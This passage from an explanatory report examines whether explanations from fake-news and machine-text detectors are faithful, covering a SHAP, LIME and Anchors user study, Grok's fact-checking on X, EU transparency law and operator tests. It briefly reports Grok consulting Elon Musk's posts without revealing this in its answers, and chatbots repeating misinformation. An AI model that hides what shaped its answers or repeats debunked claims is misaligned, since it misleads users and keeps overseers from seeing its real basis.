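The most direct comparison of faithfulness with people's preferences concerns a related task, detecting machine-written text. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested SHAP, LIME and Anchors on three detectors and 305 documents.

One test of faithfulness used documents assembled from random human-written and ChatGPT-written sentences. If a detector called such a document machine-written, a faithful explanation should usually rank a word from a machine-written sentence as most important. The top-ranked word came from a sentence that matched the detector's verdict 69% of the time for SHAP, 55% for LIME and 57% for random scores. Anchors gives an unranked set of words, and on average 59% of them came from matching sentences.

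The researchers then recruited 36 students with a background in computer science. Each participant first saw a detector's decisions on one set of documents and predicted its decisions on another set. They then saw explanations for the first set, all from the same method, and predicted the decisions on the second set again. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it showed why the detector made its decision.

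| Method | Expected source of top-ranked or selected words | Correct predictions before explanations | Correct predictions after | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 69% | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchors | 59% | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| LIME | 55% | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |

Participants liked LIME best, yet their predictions became significantly worse after they saw its explanations. SHAP did best on the faithfulness test. Predictions also improved most after participants saw SHAP's explanations, but that improvement could have been due to chance. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users, but recommend SHAP to researchers inspecting a model or dataset.

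LIME may have misled people because it displayed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word. A short list can suggest that a few words decided the verdict, even when the detector responds to an agency's overall style. LIME's scores also varied so much between runs that a participant might have learned a different pattern from another run. The study can't separate these possible causes.

The evidence that SHAP was the most faithful is also inconsistent. When the researchers deleted ten tokens from documents that the detectors had classified correctly, accuracy fell by 50.4% for tokens selected with SHAP, 46.9% with LIME and 28.3% with Anchors. Deleting tokens at random lowered it by 51.2%. The evidence for SHAP therefore comes mainly from the mixed documents and from tests of stability.

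No comparable study appears to have tested whether people can predict a fake-news detector's verdicts after seeing its explanations. The result may apply to news detectors that rely on subtle patterns of style, as detectors of machine-written text do. It is less relevant to a verifier that compares a claim with evidence.

### Detectors in use

Many people now ask Grok, the chatbot built into the social platform X, to fact-check posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Grok gave 30,390 answers, typically within a minute. X also has Community Notes, a system in which registered volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading. Of the posts that users asked Grok about, 84.4% received no note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note shown publicly. Those notes typically appeared more than seven hours after the first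 request to Grok.

Grok explains its verdicts in short public replies. An outsider can check a reply's factual statements, open any sources it links to and ask the same question again. These checks can show that a reply is wrong or unstable, but not which material determined the verdict. Even a reply with accurate sources may leave out something that influenced it.

In July 2025, the researcher Simon Willison found that Grok looked up posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). Willison could see this because Grok displayed its searches, but someone who read only the final answer could have missed it. A search log is better evidence of what a model retrieved than the model's written explanation, although retrieving a post doesn't prove that it changed the answer.

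Outsiders can examine more of Community Notes, because X publishes data on the notes, including the history of each note's status. *Asking Grok* (2026) used this data and found little overlap between the posts that attract notes and those that users ask Grok about. A note gives readers reasons to doubt a post and isn't presented as a description of a model's computation, so they can judge it by its evidence without asking whether it reports a detector's reasons.

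Fact-checkers also build AI tools. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) describes Dubawa AI, which the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Abuja, Nigeria, develops for local media and the public. A journalist can check a verdict from such a tool against original documents and the newsroom's own reporting. To find out what produced the verdict, the journalist would still have to change the claim or its evidence and run the tool again.

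Readers can't assume that a confident-sounding chatbot is right. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several of them repeated misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had published its checks.

Outsiders have few ways to test the explanations of deployed systems such as Grok. Without the model's weights, they can't use Integrated Gradients, and running LIME with 1,000 altered texts for each of Grok's 30,390 answers would take about 30 million requests.

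Small detectors take less computation to test, but generating explanations for them can still be slow. In experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues, LIME and SHAP took about 30 seconds per document for the RoBERTa-based detectors. Anchors took about five minutes even with a reduced search, and with its default settings it often hadn't finished after an hour. Grok typically takes 59 seconds to reply, so the operator of a similar service would have to test a sample of explanations in advance instead of testing each one before displaying it.

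### What European law requires

Fake-news detectors affect publishers as well as readers. In *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025) argue that operators are responsible to both, and suggest publishing explanations or traceable justifications so that others can challenge the verdicts. EU law already requires platforms to give reasons for some of the decisions they make with detectors.

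*Article 17* of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies when a hosting service restricts content because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people and suspending an account. The service has to give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons, which must include:

- the restriction imposed and, where relevant, its duration and geographical scope
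- the facts and circumstances the service relied on
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the service thinks the content violates it
- how the user can challenge the decision

If a platform showed the Port Ellery story to fewer people because a detector had classified it as fake, it would owe such a statement to the person who posted it, but not to every reader. A reply from Grok under the story restricts nothing, so it wouldn't trigger the duty by itself. A warning label that leaves the story's reach unchanged is a less clear case, because the article's examples of reduced visibility don't mention labels.

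The requirement to state the facts "relied on" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. If the platform reduced the story's reach only because the story lacked an agency name, a statement that gave the unnamed insiders as the reason would misreport the basis for the decision. In a complaint about YouTube, the German civil rights organisation GFF reads the article as requiring a platform to identify which aspect of the content it disputes. The statement must also be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively.

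But Article 17 concerns the platform's decision, which may differ from the detector's verdict. A moderator might read a story the detector flagged and restrict it because of the water authority's tests. The tests would then be the true reason for the decision, even if the detector had reacted to the missing agency name. The platform would have to disclose that it used automated detection, but the article doesn't require word scores, an account of the model's computation or a deletion test. When a detector acts alone, the platform has no moderator's reason to report, and a well-written justification could hide what caused the restriction.

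Outsiders can see some of these statements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, online platforms must send them to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how platforms upload them automatically. Researchers can count the restrictions and the stated grounds, but to test faithfulness they would also need the original post and access to the detector.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. A person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

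This right doesn't cover ordinary fake-news detectors, because the relevant list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, but not the general sorting or labelling of news. A detector might fall under the list if it were intended for another use, such as helping police judge the reliability of evidence or influencing an election. Article 86 requires a clear and meaningful explanation, and a false account of the system's role would hardly meet that requirement. But like Article 17, it doesn't prescribe a test of whether the explanation matches what drove the model's output.

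### Checks before showing explanations to users

An operator has access that outsiders lack and can test explanations before readers see them. The first step is to run the same items several times without changing anything to learn how often the verdicts and explanations vary by chance. The next test depends on the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | What the operator changes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
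| Highlighted words | Deletes them, then deletes the same number of random words from the original | Confidence falls about equally both times |
| Selected evidence | Replaces it with evidence for the opposite verdict | The verdict stays the same |
| Reasons written before the verdict | Deletes all the reasons and any statement of the verdict, then has the same model decide again | The verdict and confidence stay the same |
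| Reasons written after the verdict | Asks for reasons for the opposite verdict | The model argues equally well for both |
| Any kind | Changes only the publisher's name | The verdict changes but the explanation doesn't mention the publisher |

A warning sign justifies investigation but doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. A verdict can stay the same after a cited cue is removed because other cues support it, and a model may be able to argue for either verdict even if its original reasons were accurate. The operator should also insert cues that the detector is likely to have learned, such as an agency's name, because readers and explanation methods may overlook them.

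An operator can keep these checks manageable by running them on a random sample of real traffic. If the operator tests 300 items and finds no undisclosed effect of the publisher's name, the true rate of such effects is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. This bound applies only to the names and kinds of article in the sample. The operator would need separate samples for other languages or topics, since a detector may use different cues for those.

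The user test should contain as many wrong verdicts as correct ones, so that agreeing with everything doesn't look like good judgement. It should compare explanations with a bare verdict and with the evidence alone, and record how many correct and how many wrong verdicts people accept. An operator would need roughly 800 judgements of wrong verdicts in each group to reliably detect a seven-point change in how often people accept them, such as the one in the exam study by Palod and colleagues. With four wrong verdicts per participant, that means at least 200 people per group. In a separate task, participants should predict how the detector will respond to an altered article, such as the Port Ellery story with an agency's name added.

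Some explanations will fail the faithfulness checks but still help readers find relevant evidence. The operator can display them under a heading such as "Evidence about this claim" instead of "Why the detector flagged this story". For a restriction covered by Article 17, the platform still has to state the facts it relied on, so changing the heading isn't enough. The operator should also record which model version, prompt and evidence sources it tested, and repeat the checks whenever any of these change.
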